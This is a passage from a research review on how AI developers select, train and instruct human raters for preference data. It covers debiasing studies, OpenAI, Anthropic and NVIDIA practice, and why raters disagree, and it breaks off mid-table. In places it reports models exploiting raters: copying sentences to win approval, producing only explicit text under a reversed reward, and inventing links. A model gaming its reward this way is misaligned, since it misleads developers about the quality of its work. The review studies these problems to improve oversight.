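The researchers measured error with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and what happened, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 25% chance scores 0.125 if it doesn't happen and 1.125 if it does. Training improved these scores by 6% to 11% compared with the control group. The gain was about 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations, the unit used for workplace raters.

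This is some of the strongest evidence that training can improve people's judgement. The improvement appeared in all four years, and trained forecasters were still ahead at the end of each nine-month tournament. Each year's comparison included about 210 to 400 forecasters. It left out people who answered few questions, so the result applies to those who kept participating.

Chang and colleagues also found that trained forecasters were more accurate when they reported having compared an event with similar past ones. They found no such benefit from lessons about political actors and institutions. Forecasters who revised their estimates more often were more accurate, but veterans of earlier tournaments did not significantly outperform newcomers. Experience therefore seems to be a poor substitute for effort on each question, although forecasters who try harder may simply be better at forecasting.

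The gain is also much smaller than the word "superjudge" implies. An hour of training made ordinary forecasters somewhat better, whereas a tournament identified superforecasters by scoring thousands of predictions and selecting the people who made the best ones.

### Training people out of biases

The same part of the American intelligence community paid for training against biases in general reasoning. For *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues recruited 278 people for one experiment and 269 for another, and randomly assigned them to watch a 30-minute video or play a computer game for about an hour. The video and the game both explained three biases and how to counter them. In the first experiment, these included confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and interpret evidence so that it supports what one already believes.

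Only the games gave people practice and personal feedback. In one of them, players searched for a missing neighbour and made decisions that revealed their biases. After each level, they found out how biased they had been and tried more problems. The researchers tested everyone before the training, immediately after it, and 8 or 12 weeks later.

| Experiment and training | Reduction in bias immediately | Reduction at follow-up |
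|---|---|---|
| First experiment, game | 46% | 35% after 8 weeks |
| First experiment, video | 19% | 20% after 8 weeks |
| Second experiment, game | 32% | 24% after 12 weeks |
| Second experiment, video | 26% | 19% after 12 weeks |

In the first experiment, people who watched the video scored 69 out of 100 on a test of recognising biases immediately afterwards, compared with 59 for those who played the game. But the players gave fewer biased answers, so, as with error training at work, knowing what a bias looks like did not ensure that people avoided it.

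Feedback and practice may explain the games' advantage, but the games also lasted twice as long and taught extra rules of logic and statistics. A bigger weakness is that neither experiment had an untrained group, so people may have given less biased answers the second time partly because they had seen similar questions before. About a fifth of those who finished the training session also did not complete the follow-up.

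Experiments that compare trained people with an untrained group usually show smaller gains. Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025) gathered 54 randomized trials for their *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* and found an average gain of 0.26 standard deviations, which puts the average trained student ahead of about 60% of untrained ones. Every trial had an unclear or high risk of bias in its methods, so the true gain may be even smaller. They also found that the bias of judging probability by resemblance to a typical case was hard to correct, although it fell sharply in Morewedge and colleagues' second experiment.

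Longer courses may achieve more. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Debias Reasoning* (Bishop et al., 2026) compared students who had a semester of training with students in other philosophy classes. The training reduced most of the biases it covered by more than 0.80 standard deviations, for up to 16 months. It did not reduce the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of one result makes the opposite result more likely.

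### What carries over to rating AI?

According to Morewedge and colleagues, whether people can become expert at a kind of judgement seems to depend on how clear the feedback is, how often the outcome occurs and what determines it. Weather forecasters meet these conditions. They make a prediction, see whether it rains, and become good at judging how likely rain is. A rater could similarly check a mathematical answer against a key, or run a program to see whether it works. Practice with feedback should therefore help most with such tasks, and the Czech experiment on machine-written text is consistent with this.

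No later event will show which summary of the beach date post was better. A developer can still train raters with expert scores, as employers do, and the workplace results suggest that this would bring the raters' scores closer to the experts'. That is useful if the experts judge well, but the training will also teach every rater any habit the experts share.

AI raters' work is also less stable. A meeting between a manager and an employee looks much the same from year to year, so a lesson about it stays useful, but new AI models make new kinds of mistakes. The expert who was good at spotting AI articles until o1-Pro came out hadn't forgotten anything, but the old clues no longer worked. A follow-up test after 12 weeks shows whether people remember a lesson, but for raters the lesson must also still apply to the models they are rating.

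The debiasing results apply less directly to rating AI answers. The games might reduce raters' habit of preferring answers that match their own views, which resembles confirmation bias. But the games did not teach people to resist being swayed by length or attractive formatting. A developer would have to build exercises for those habits and design them to avoid the overcorrection that error training can cause.

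This matters for Irving and Askell's plan because they wanted judges for questions that have no other source of truth. Nobody can measure a judge's accuracy on such questions, so they planned to begin with questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judges don't, then move towards harder ones. They hoped that skill in weighing arguments would carry over between subjects even where expert knowledge does not.

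Some evidence supports that hope. The first game also reduced forms of confirmation bias it had not covered, and the improvement lasted at least two months. *Debiasing Your Decisions*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a later test of the same game by Sellier and colleagues (2019), in which business students decided whether to go ahead with a risky race in a case study. Those who had already played the game were 29% less likely to choose to race, the decision that confirmation bias favoured. The effect was as strong after six weeks or more as after 11 days.

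But few researchers have looked for such effects. For *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021) searched for studies of lasting results. They found 12 that tested people at least two weeks after training, and only one of these tested whether the benefit carried over to a different kind of task. Skill in one subject often doesn't carry over to another. For example, the weather forecasters who judged the chance of rain so well were overconfident when they answered general knowledge questions.

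A developer could test whether the benefit of training carries over to another subject before relying on it. For example, one group of raters could practise comparing mathematical answers and receive feedback, while another group receives only the written instructions. Both groups would then judge history answers that the developer has already checked. If the trained group is no more accurate on history, there is little reason to expect its training to help in a subject where nobody knows the answers.

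## How have AI developers trained and instructed their raters?

OpenAI has published an unusually detailed account of how its rating process changed. In 2019, its outsourced raters often chose a different summary from the one its researchers would have chosen. In 2020, after OpenAI rebuilt the process, raters agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. Training was only one of many changes, so it is unclear how much it contributed. Other developers have put more effort into selecting raters than into teaching them, and NVIDIA raised agreement in one dataset mainly by discarding conflicting labels.

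### What went wrong in 2019

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2 to summarize Reddit posts and news articles. The raters worked through Scale AI, a data-labelling company. They saw each post with four summaries and picked the best one. The instructions for Reddit posts were only a few lines long. They described a good summary as one that was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own, and a bad summary as one that added information that wasn't in the post. The researchers also supplied about 100 comparisons they had judged themselves.

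Scale AI held most raters to the researchers' standard indirectly. It taught the task to a few trusted raters and used the items on which several of them agreed as gold items. It mixed these into the freelancers' work, tracked each person's performance on them, and removed those who did badly. Freelancers therefore stayed on the project by matching the trusted raters, and were only occasionally checked against the researchers' own choices.

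Afterwards, two researchers judged 100 of the items that raters had already judged:

| Who chose the same Reddit summary | Agreement rate | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 61% | 0.48 |
| Two raters | 46% | 0.28 |
| A researcher and a rater | 38% | 0.17 |
| Two people guessing | 25% | 0 |

If the raters had only been more careless than the researchers, a rater should have agreed with a researcher more often than with another rater, because only one of the two would be careless. The opposite happened, which suggests that the raters shared a standard of their own. On a simpler task, choosing the happiest of four ways to continue a story, the figures followed the expected order. Two raters agreed 38% of the time, a rater and a researcher 44%, and two researchers 62%. (The paper's main text puts agreement between researchers and raters on Reddit summaries at 46%.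 That is the appendix's figure for two raters, so it is probably a slip, but if it is right, the evidence for a separate standard is weaker.)

Ziegler and colleagues suspect that many raters judged accuracy by checking whether a summary copied the post, since this was quick. The instructions did not discourage copying. Raters preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to a human-written summary 97% of the time. The trained model copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles.

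The project's pace made such problems harder to fix. The model kept training while the raters worked, so by the time Scale AI identified a poor rater, the reward model might already have learned from that person's labels. Raters also had no way to stop a faulty training run. One night a coding error reversed the reward. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write only that, and the researchers noticed only after training had finished.

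### How OpenAI rebuilt the process

For the 2020 project, Stiennon and colleagues collected comparisons in large batches, which left time to check the labels before training on them. They also dealt with the raters directly:

1. **Learning the task.** The researchers judged many summaries themselves, hired a few raters to do the same, and discussed the disagreements. Only then did they write instructions for a larger group. These explained Reddit and its slang, described what makes a good summary, and included a worked comparison.
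2. **Onboarding.** New raters completed paid practice on a shared set of summaries. On some comparisons they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen, and why. OpenAI kept those who reached a minimum speed and a minimum level of agreement with the researchers.
3. **Rating.** Raters wrote down what each summary seemed to mean before they read the post, then made the comparison.
4. **Feedback.** Between 10% and 20% of each rater's items came from a pool that other raters also judged. The researchers used these items to measure agreement and showed raters where they had differed.
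5. **Calibration.** The researchers occasionally did the same comparisons as the raters. For each rater, they worked out how confident the person had to be for their choices to match the researchers' 80% of the time. They used only these more confident labels when choosing between reward models.

Throughout the project, raters could ask questions in a chat room, attend office hours and sometimes discuss disagreements with a researcher on a video call. OpenAI paid them by the hour rather than per comparison, and dismissed the weakest performers.

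Raters' standards can drift over a long project. To detect this, the researchers included comparisons between an early model's summaries and human-written ones in most batches. A change in how often raters preferred the model's summaries would have suggested that their standards had shifted, but the rate stayed roughly constant.

### How much did the raters improve?

The raw figures exaggerate the improvement, because raters chose between four summaries in 2019 and between two in 2020. Two people guessing at random would agree on 25% of choices between four options and 50% of choices between two. Correcting for chance agreement gives (0.38 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or 0.17, for the 2019 raters and (0.77 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.54, for the 2020 raters.

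| | 2019: best of four | 2020: better of two |
|---|---|---|
| Rater and researcher, agreement rate | 38% | 77% |
| Rater and researcher, chance-corrected | 0.17 | 0.54 |
| Two researchers, agreement rate | 61% | 73% |
| Two researchers, chance-corrected | 0.48 | 0.46 |

The rise in raters' agreement with researchers is probably real. If the new task had simply been easier, the researchers should also have agreed more with one another, but their chance-corrected agreement hardly changed. The rise is also well outside the margins of error. The 77% figure covers summaries from only one model, but there is still a rise across all the training data, where raters matched researchers 73% of the time, or 0.46 after correcting for chance.

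The raters' standard seems to have changed as well. In 2019, copied sentences beat human-written summaries almost every time, but in 2020 they did poorly against other summaries of Reddit posts. The change in raters may not be the only reason, since the 2020 team also removed very short human-written summaries, which tended to be poor, from the dataset.

For news articles, the 2020 raters still preferred the first three sentences of the article to the human-written summary. The researchers sampled 143 of these judgements, including 20 in which the copied sentences had won by a wide margin. The raters' explanations made sense. In 13 of the 20 cases, the human-written summary left out a key point, often because its author expected readers to have seen the headline, and in 10 it included facts that weren't in the article. So at least some of the 2019 raters' preference for copying may have been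 correct, in which case training it out of them would have made their judgements worse.

### Why the comparison can't isolate training

Almost everything about the raters' work changed between the two projects:

- OpenAI selected and dismissed raters according to their agreement with its own researchers.
- Hourly pay gave raters no reason to rush.
- The instructions were longer and more specific.
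- New raters practised with feedback and continued to receive it.
- Raters could talk to the researchers.
- Each comparison involved two summaries instead of four, and raters had to interpret the summaries before reading the post.
- Newer models wrote the summaries.

Selecting the best applicants can raise raters' average agreement with researchers even if no one learns anything. Suppose applicants match the researchers on 70% of comparisons on average, with a standard deviation of five percentage points. If the developer keeps the better half, the average rises to 74%. To measure the effect of training, a developer would have to randomly assign new recruits to practise with or without feedback, keep all of them, and test both groups on the same items.

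Researchers working alone agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, compared with 95% after discussion. This suggests that discussion may have been one of the changes that mattered. The chat room and calls gave raters some opportunity for such discussions, but a rater may defer to the person who decides whether the rater keeps the job.

When Stiennon and colleagues left out the labels of raters who agreed with the researchers less often, the reward model did not improve. Leaving out low-confidence labels made it worse. OpenAI had already dismissed the weakest raters, so the remaining mistakes may have been mostly random, and random mistakes do fairly little harm to reward models. The filters also reduced the amount of data, and the team found that doubling the data raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1%. Because more data helped, they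 usually bought only one label for each comparison.

### Detailed instructions for InstructGPT

Some of the requests that InstructGPT's raters saw concerned sensitive topics. Ouyang and colleagues therefore used the screening test to find people who could recognise harmful answers and understood the concerns of different groups. It had four parts:

- Applicants flagged sensitive text, and the researchers measured how often they agreed with its own labels. The usual minimum was 75%.
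- They ranked several answers to the same request, again with a minimum of about 75% agreement.
- They wrote answers to sensitive requests, which the researchers scored out of 7. The usual minimum was 6.
- They listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to identify sensitive speech.

The researchers treated these minimums as flexible and used their judgement to make the final choice. The test measured much more than skill at comparing answers, which may help explain why the raters who passed it agreed with each other no more than the unscreened raters did.

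About 40 raters joined the team and went through onboarding. Their instructions were more specific about trade-offs than those for the summaries. In the final evaluations, for example, raters normally put truthfulness and harmlessness before helpfulness, but they could put helpfulness first if one answer was much more helpful, was only slightly less truthful or harmless, and did not concern a high-stakes matter such as medical or legal advice. Raters who were still unsure were to choose the answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

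The team also stopped asking raters whether an answer was potentially harmful. That question required guessing how somebody might use the answer, and raters couldn't answer it reliably. The team asked narrower questions instead, such as whether the answer contained violent content or insulted a protected group.

In a voluntary survey, all 19 raters who responded said the instructions made their task clear. Yet the raters who produced the training data disagreed with each other on more than a quarter of comparisons. A developer therefore can't tell whether raters apply the instructions the same way just from their saying that the instructions are clear.

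A further test showed that the raters did apply similar standards. The researchers divided them into five groups and trained reward models on the ratings of four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of raters in those four groups 72.4% of the time and the choices of raters in the remaining group 69.6% of the time. If each group had followed its own standard, accuracy on the remaining group would have been much lower.

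### Lighter instructions at Anthropic

Anthropic deliberately let its raters rely mostly on their own ideas of what was helpful or harmful, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Raters held open-ended conversations with a model and chose the better of two replies at each turn. The researchers hoped that a large and varied collection of these choices would be as useful as a smaller one with stricter checks.

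The researchers selected raters by reading their conversations, on the theory that people who wrote well and raised interesting topics would also be better judges of the replies. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, they concentrated on about 20 workers who had produced roughly 80% of the data. They eventually gave regular work to about 30 selected raters, and answered their questions and discussed difficult cases with them every day.

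Anthropic's researchers later found that they agreed with the raters' choices only about 63% of the time, or 0.26 after correcting for chance. OpenAI's corrected figure in 2020 was 0.54. The task may explain part of the difference, because Anthropic's raters chose their own topics, and replies became harder to compare as the conversations grew more sophisticated. The researchers also found that raters who often discussed difficult subjects tended to have lower agreement scores. Dismissing raters for low agreement would therefore have removed some of those doing the most demanding work.

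Anthropic's raters often preferred replies with links that didn't work, even though the expanded instructions warned against them. The instructions explained that the model had no internet access and often invented websites, so raters should be very suspicious of any link it gave. They also included an example of a bad reply with such a link. But they were on a separate page, so some raters may never have read them, and the researchers did not expect much fact-checking. Practice items with dead links and immediate feedback might have worked better, but Anthropic did not test this.

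Reward models trained on the labels still did much better than ordinary language models on a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. But a later comparison by NVIDIA suggests the labels were less useful for finer distinctions.

### A short test for AlpacaFarm

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) used a qualification test in *AlpacaFarm*. Five student authors judged the same pairs of answers and picked 25 on which most of them agreed. They gave these pairs to applicants and kept the 16 whose judgments most often matched the students'.

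Luck has a large effect on scores in a test this short. An applicant who would agree with the authors on 75% of such questions in the long run has about a 15% chance of scoring 16 or lower out of 25, and about a 21% chance of scoring 21 or higher. The authors also left out questions on which they had no majority, so the test could not measure how applicants handled the most disputed cases.

Under the guideline, raters were to consider whether an answer was helpful, natural and accurate, and which one they liked better aesthetically, then decide using their own judgement and preference. Its examples settled a few questions the general advice did not. In one, the task was to replace the first verb in "I love surfing" with a synonym. One answer changed "love" to "hate", and the other was a fragment about going surfing the next day. Both were wrong, but raters were to prefer the first because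 it at least changed the verb.

The raters agreed 66% of the time, or 0.32 when corrected for chance. They preferred the longer answer 62% of the time and answers with lists 69% of the time. The longer answers may have been better, but neither the test nor the guideline was designed to show whether raters overvalued length and formatting.

Dubois and colleagues also compared each rater's choices with GPT-4's and removed one rater whose choices matched only about half the time, as random choices would. This is an easy way to catch careless work. A stricter cutoff would be riskier because it would favour raters who share GPT-4's tendencies.

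### NVIDIA's courses, reviews and discarded labels

NVIDIA used far more raters for its HelpSteer datasets, about 200 for *HelpSteer* (2023) and about 1,000, all in the United States, for *HelpSteer2* (2024). The raters for the first dataset worked through Scale AI and took an introductory course that ended with a test on 35 sample answers. At least two people then reviewed each annotation, in addition to automatic checks.

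The raters scored answers from 0 to 4 on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. NVIDIA measured how closely the raters agreed using a version of kappa that treats a gap between 0 and 4 as much more serious than a gap between 0 and 1. For helpfulness in HelpSteer2, kappa rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after efforts to improve agreement.

For a later release, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, also collected preference comparisons. Three to five raters judged most pairs. They scored each answer separately before saying which was better and by how much, and they wrote their reasons. Ziegler and colleagues (2019) had similarly suggested that raters might describe a summary's faults instead of picking the best summary, because two people who disagree about which fault is worst can still agree that both faults are real.

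The raters' initial kappa was 0.489. NVIDIA then kept only the three most similar judgements of each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs on which even these were far apart. For example, if four raters gave scores of −3, −1, 2 and 3, the closest three were −1, 2 and 3, and the gap between −1 and 3 was too wide to keep the pair. These two steps raised kappa to 0.843. Dropping pairs whose average score was close to zero raised it to 0.878.

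None of these steps made any rater more accurate. Keeping only the most similar judgements raises agreement even when people are guessing. If five people toss coins to choose between two answers, at least three will always make the same choice, so the three most similar judgements will agree perfectly. The effect was smaller in NVIDIA's data because its scale had more than two options and many pairs had fewer than five raters, but its final agreement figure of 0.878 still can't be compared with figures for unfiltered labels.

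The resulting data were still useful. In October 2024, a reward model that combined the scores and comparisons ranked first among more than 140 on RewardBench, a public benchmark. Wang and colleagues also cite an earlier test on the part of RewardBench that measures whether models can tell a good answer from a great one. Reward models trained on Anthropic's data or on the first HelpSteer dataset scored no more than 60%, where guessing would score 50%, while one trained on HelpSteer2 scored above 80%. The researchers attribute the low scores to noisy labels, though the answers in the datasets also came from different models, so the raters may not be the main reason. But the raters for the first HelpSteer dataset had taken a course and passed a test, so this kind of preparation does not guarantee data that can teach a model fine distinctions.

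### Why the agreement figures don't rank the projects

The table shows why it would be a mistake to rank the projects by agreement and credit the top project's result to its training.

| Project | Main preparation or check | What raters did with close pairs | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Practice with feedback, then regular feedback | Could express indifference, but the agreement rate excludes these cases | 77% with researchers |
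| Ouyang and colleagues | Screening, onboarding and detailed instructions | Could rank answers as tied | 72.6% with each other |
| Anthropic's 2022 assistant | Checks of raters' writing | Chose an option near the middle, and the dataset excludes the weakest preferences | 63% with researchers |
| Dubois and colleagues | A 25-question test | Chose "slightly better", but as rarely as possible | 66% with each other |
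| Wang and colleagues | Separate scores and written reasons | Had to choose, unless neither answer was valid | Kappa of 0.489 before filtering |

Some of these figures measure how often raters agree with researchers, and others measure how often raters agree with each other. Close pairs cause much of the disagreement, and each project handled them differently. Leaving them out raises a project's agreement rate even if its raters are no better. A developer would learn more about whether its training works by testing its own raters before and after training, alongside an untrained group, with the same kind of items and the same rule for ties.

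### What outsiders know about current practice

Much less is public about how the leading companies prepare raters today. Dubois and colleagues complained in 2023 that companies had published too little for outsiders to understand how they trained models on human feedback. As Lambert points out, the companies also don't disclose what share of their labels comes from humans rather than AI, so even outsiders who know how raters are trained can't tell how much that training still affects the latest models.

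Other developers, such as the Skywork and Thomson Reuters teams, have recently described more structured work than Anthropic's in 2022, but their accounts don't show whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google now prepare their raters in the same way.

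## When raters disagree, is one of them wrong?

Two raters who choose different answers may both be right. If one of them was careless, or neither knew the rule, training and clearer instructions can improve the labels. If they want different things from an AI system, training can make them agree only if at least one of them applies a standard they reject. The labels look the same in both cases, so a developer has to find out why raters disagree before deciding what to do.

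### Four kinds of disagreement

The simplest cause of disagreement is carelessness. When an AI system only repeated a user's message, the same person scored the reply 47 out of 100 on one occasion and 1 on another. Ghafouri and colleagues, who found the case, suspect that the rater didn't read the reply the first time. Practice and feedback can remove some slips like this, and pooling ratings removes many of the rest.

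Raters sometimes disagree because the task is unclear. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, give the example of a user who told a model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one answer, the model described itself as a robust and scalable server. In the other, it displayed a command line and waited for input. A guideline to prefer the answer that acts out the role, with training in how to apply it, could make the labels consistent, but this user may have wanted the other answer.

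Raters also differ in expertise. Another user asked for an algorithm to find a generator of a multiplicative group, and one answer recommended the Sieve of Eratosthenes. The sieve finds prime numbers, so the answer is wrong, but a rater needs some number theory to notice. Short training in how to rate won't supply that knowledge. The developer has to either find raters who already have it or give raters a way to check the answer.

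The last cause is a difference in values. Two models were asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One listed some, and the other replied that physical discipline is not acceptable. Two attentive raters with equal knowledge of animals can disagree about which answer is better. Training can't settle which rater is right, though it can stop the disagreement from showing in the labels.

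Real disagreements are often harder to sort. *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic online comments, tried to assign each disagreement a cause. Besides errors and differences of perspective, it found cases where both labels were correct and cases that followed from an earlier disagreement about the same comment. It also needed a category for unexplained disagreements.

### How often is it a mistake?

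Zhang and colleagues examined two collections of preference comparisons, MultiPref and NVIDIA's HelpSteer2, in which several people had judged each pair of answers. MultiPref had four raters per pair, and the HelpSteer2 data included the disagreements that NVIDIA had removed before release. Raters preferred different answers on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where every preference was slight. The researchers then read samples of these pairs and recorded one or more likely causes for each.

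| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answers | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer that raters missed or weighed differently | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

Disagreements about when and how a model should refuse a request were also common in MultiPref but rare in HelpSteer2. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from raters' individual preferences, not their mistakes.

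The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the table suggests, because the researchers inferred the causes from the answers instead of asking the raters. When three of the researchers sorted the same pairs independently, their chance-corrected agreement was just under 0.6. Also, when two answers differ in length, a rater's choice may not reflect a considered preference for long or short answers. The rater may have used length as a shortcut, which is the kind of error that training tries to correct. But the table does show that factual mistakes account for a minority of the disagreements, so teaching raters to check facts would not resolve most of them.

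Reward models' scores tend to obscure these splits. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on averaged HelpSteer2 scores. Its scores for two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points when the raters agreed on the better one, and by 1.34 points when some raters strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other. A language model trained with this reward model would learn to favour an answer that only one side prefers almost as strongly as an answer that all the raters prefer.

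A more direct way to find mistakes is to ask the people who may have made them. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators labelled how pairs of sentences relate and explained each label. They then saw everyone's labels and explanations and judged all of them, including their own. A label counted as an error only if the people who had given it rejected all their own explanations for it. An unusual opinion is therefore not counted as an error if its holder stands by it, though some people may defer to the others, as they do in discussions.

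### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Specialists should make fewer mistakes than other raters, so their disagreements are more likely to have other causes. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three certified psychiatrists to rate AI answers to people describing mental health problems. Expert A treated children and adolescents and had four years of clinical experience. Expert B treated adults and had 13 years. Expert C treated both groups, had eight years, and took a cultural approach to psychiatry.

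The researchers wrote messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions, drinking and attention disorders, and varied how severe each problem was and how openly the user described it. Four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, produced 90 answers each. The psychiatrists did not know which model had written which answer. They scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities:

- how severe any harm could be
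- how likely harm was
- correctness
- relevance
- active listening
- empathy
- boundaries, meaning how clearly the answer explained the AI's limits and when to seek professional help
- practical encouragement

The raters had detailed descriptions of every point on every scale. Before starting, they spent 90 minutes going through the scales, scoring practice answers and discussing their disagreements, much as in frame-of-reference training.

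Their scores still varied widely. Jafari and colleagues measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers. It ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening, where anything below 0.40 counts as poor. Raters disagreed most on answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, and least on answers about attention disorders. The gap between the suicide and attention disorder answers was statistically significant but small, at 0.14 points on the five-point scale.

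In interviews afterwards, each psychiatrist described a different idea of a good answer. Expert A first asked "could this hurt someone?" and generally passed answers that avoided harm, even if they offered little help. Expert B wanted answers that would lead people to seek help, and considered a safe but cold reply a failure because the user might close the chat and not try again. Expert C thought advice suited to one cultural community could be wrong for another. Since a model has no way to check a user's circumstances, Expert C wanted its answers to state its limits openly.

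These principles explain the scores for boundaries. Expert C gave high marks only to answers that explicitly reminded users they were talking to an AI, not a professional. Few did, so C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. Expert A thought an answer set suitable boundaries if it suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy, so A gave scores of 3, 4 and 5. On average, A's scores were 1.7 points higher than C's. Neither expert was careless, and both positions are defensible.

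Jafari and colleagues doubt that more calibration would help, because one expert would have to abandon a clinical philosophy. They seem right about the underlying dispute, but a more specific rule could still have raised agreement. The description of a 4 required a "clear role statement" and did not specify whether a referral to a doctor was enough. With one more sentence on this point, both experts would have known how to score such answers, but someone would first have had to decide which expert to overrule.

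Averaging the scores doesn't avoid that decision. If other psychiatrists differed as much as these three, about 32 of them would have to score each answer for the average score on boundaries to reach a reliability of 0.75, which counts as excellent. That average would be stable, but it would fall between standards that nobody proposed to combine.

The study has some weaknesses. Jafari and colleagues interpret Expert C's high harm scores as a sign that C saw more danger than the others did. But in their rubric a 5 means no foreseeable harm, so C apparently found the answers safe, though poor in other ways. No psychiatrist rated the same answer twice, so some of the disagreement could come from individual psychiatrists rating inconsistently. The interviews came after the ratings, and people can find principled reasons for choices they made more casually.

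The low reliability also doesn't show how often the three experts would have preferred different answers in a direct comparison. If one expert scored every answer a point lower than another, their scores would never match, but they would always prefer the same answer. Jafari and colleagues present their result as proof that such disagreement can occur among experts, and say that other panels need to repeat the test.

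### Answers with no opinion behind them

The psychiatrists could explain their standards, but Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many ratings have no stable preference behind them. They draw on decades of survey research, beginning with a 1964 study by Converse. He found that when people answered the same political questions months apart, their two sets of answers were only weakly related on several issues. Many people seemed to have answered without having an opinion.

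Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same pattern in AI ratings by searching a dataset called PRISM for people who had scored the same reply to the same message more than once. They found 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100, and judged that 25 of these reflected no real preference. One person gave the same ordinary reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

They classified another 14 as preferences that people construct on the spot. A model gave a neutral answer when asked whether the musician Kanye is a good role model, and one rater scored that same answer 87 and then 54. The rater may have seen it as balanced the first time and evasive the second. Such a score partly reflects what the rater values, but it also depends on which consideration comes to mind.

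Wording can have the same effect. One person gave harm scores of 100 and 0 to two similar requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls. Across three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, 17% of people's scores differed by more than 30 points. A lack of expertise could explain some of this, since few raters know what changing the boron level in a reactor does.

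The 44 cases can't show how common such ratings are, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent and assigned the causes by reading the messages. But the cases do show that disagreement between two raters need not mean they hold different values, since either might have answered differently an hour later.

### Does the filter remove noise or people?

If some ratings are empty, removing the people who give them might improve the data. Ghafouri and colleagues tested this on ratings from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each used their own values to score the same 150 requests from 0 (harmless) to 100 (extremely harmful). According to Ghafouri and colleagues' summary, removing inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests and moved average ratings by more than 13 points.

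The details in their appendix show a smaller effect. They split the raters into a more consistent and a less consistent half, then repeatedly drew panels of five. Panels from the more consistent half reached a different verdict from panels of all raters on 17 requests, or 11%. Panels from the less consistent half differed on 11 requests, which may overlap with the 17, and the 18.6% seems to come from adding the two figures. The 13 points is the gap between the halves, so dropping the less consistent half would raise the average by only about 6.6 points. They also did not report the effect of removing a random half, which would probably reverse some close verdicts too.

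A bigger problem is that the filter judges consistency by comparing how much a person's scores vary within a topic, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across random sets of requests. It doesn't use repeated ratings of the same request. Li and colleagues had deliberately chosen requests with different levels of harm. Suppose one rater gives four requests about self-harm 10, 30, 70 and 90, because some ask about prevention and others ask for methods. Another gives all four about 90 because the topic is dangerous. If both use the whole scale elsewhere, the filter treats the second rater as more consistent, although the first may have read more carefully.

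This could also explain why the "inconsistent" raters gave lower harm scores. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that unstable judgements are more permissive. But people who treat whole topics as dangerous will give higher scores on average, and their scores will vary less within a topic. In that case, the filter would remove people with a more permissive view and make the public seem stricter than it is.

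The filter doesn't clearly target any social group, since age, politics, education and other traits barely predicted who was inconsistent. Some of those traits do predict opinions about harm. Li and colleagues found that raters with more experience of online abuse gave higher scores, while more educated, male and liberal raters gave lower ones. But these traits on their own explained only about 2% of the variation in scores, so most of the disagreement was not between these groups.

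Other research has found that similar filters remove the wrong people. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tested filters for catching workers who click at random for the money. Most of these workers' labels looked much like those of good annotators, so the filters often caught people with minority opinions instead. The filters worked best when they removed very few people. In simulations for *NUTMEG* (2025), standard statistical methods could rate good annotators from a minority group as incompetent because those annotators consistently disagreed with the majority.

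A fairer test is to show raters some of the same items again later. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, ideally in a different session. A rater who consistently holds an unpopular view passes this test, while one who answers at random usually fails. Repeating items won't catch a consistent bad habit, such as always choosing the longer answer, so gold items are needed for that.

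### One standard or a range of views?

Before training raters, the people running a project have to decide what the labels are for. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) describes two possible aims. The prescriptive aim is to have all raters apply one standard, whatever they personally think. The descriptive aim is to record what different people think.

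A single standard suits a developer who needs a model to behave predictably, such as a social media company that needs a model to apply its own content policy. If raters disagree, either a rater misapplied the guideline or the guideline needs work. Because the standard is in writing, the company can also publish it for outsiders to criticise.

Recording the range of raters' views shows which questions people dispute. Röttger and colleagues cite a study of eight countries in which opinions about sexually explicit language varied widely, but people in every country considered support for mass murder very harmful. With such data, a developer can estimate how many users would accept a model's decision, and minority opinions don't disappear in a majority vote. But a representative record may need dozens or hundreds of raters per item, and developers can no longer treat low agreement as a sign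 of poor work.

Röttger and colleagues showed how strongly the choice affects the labels. They randomly assigned 60 people to three groups, who labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| What the group received | Agreement rate | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|
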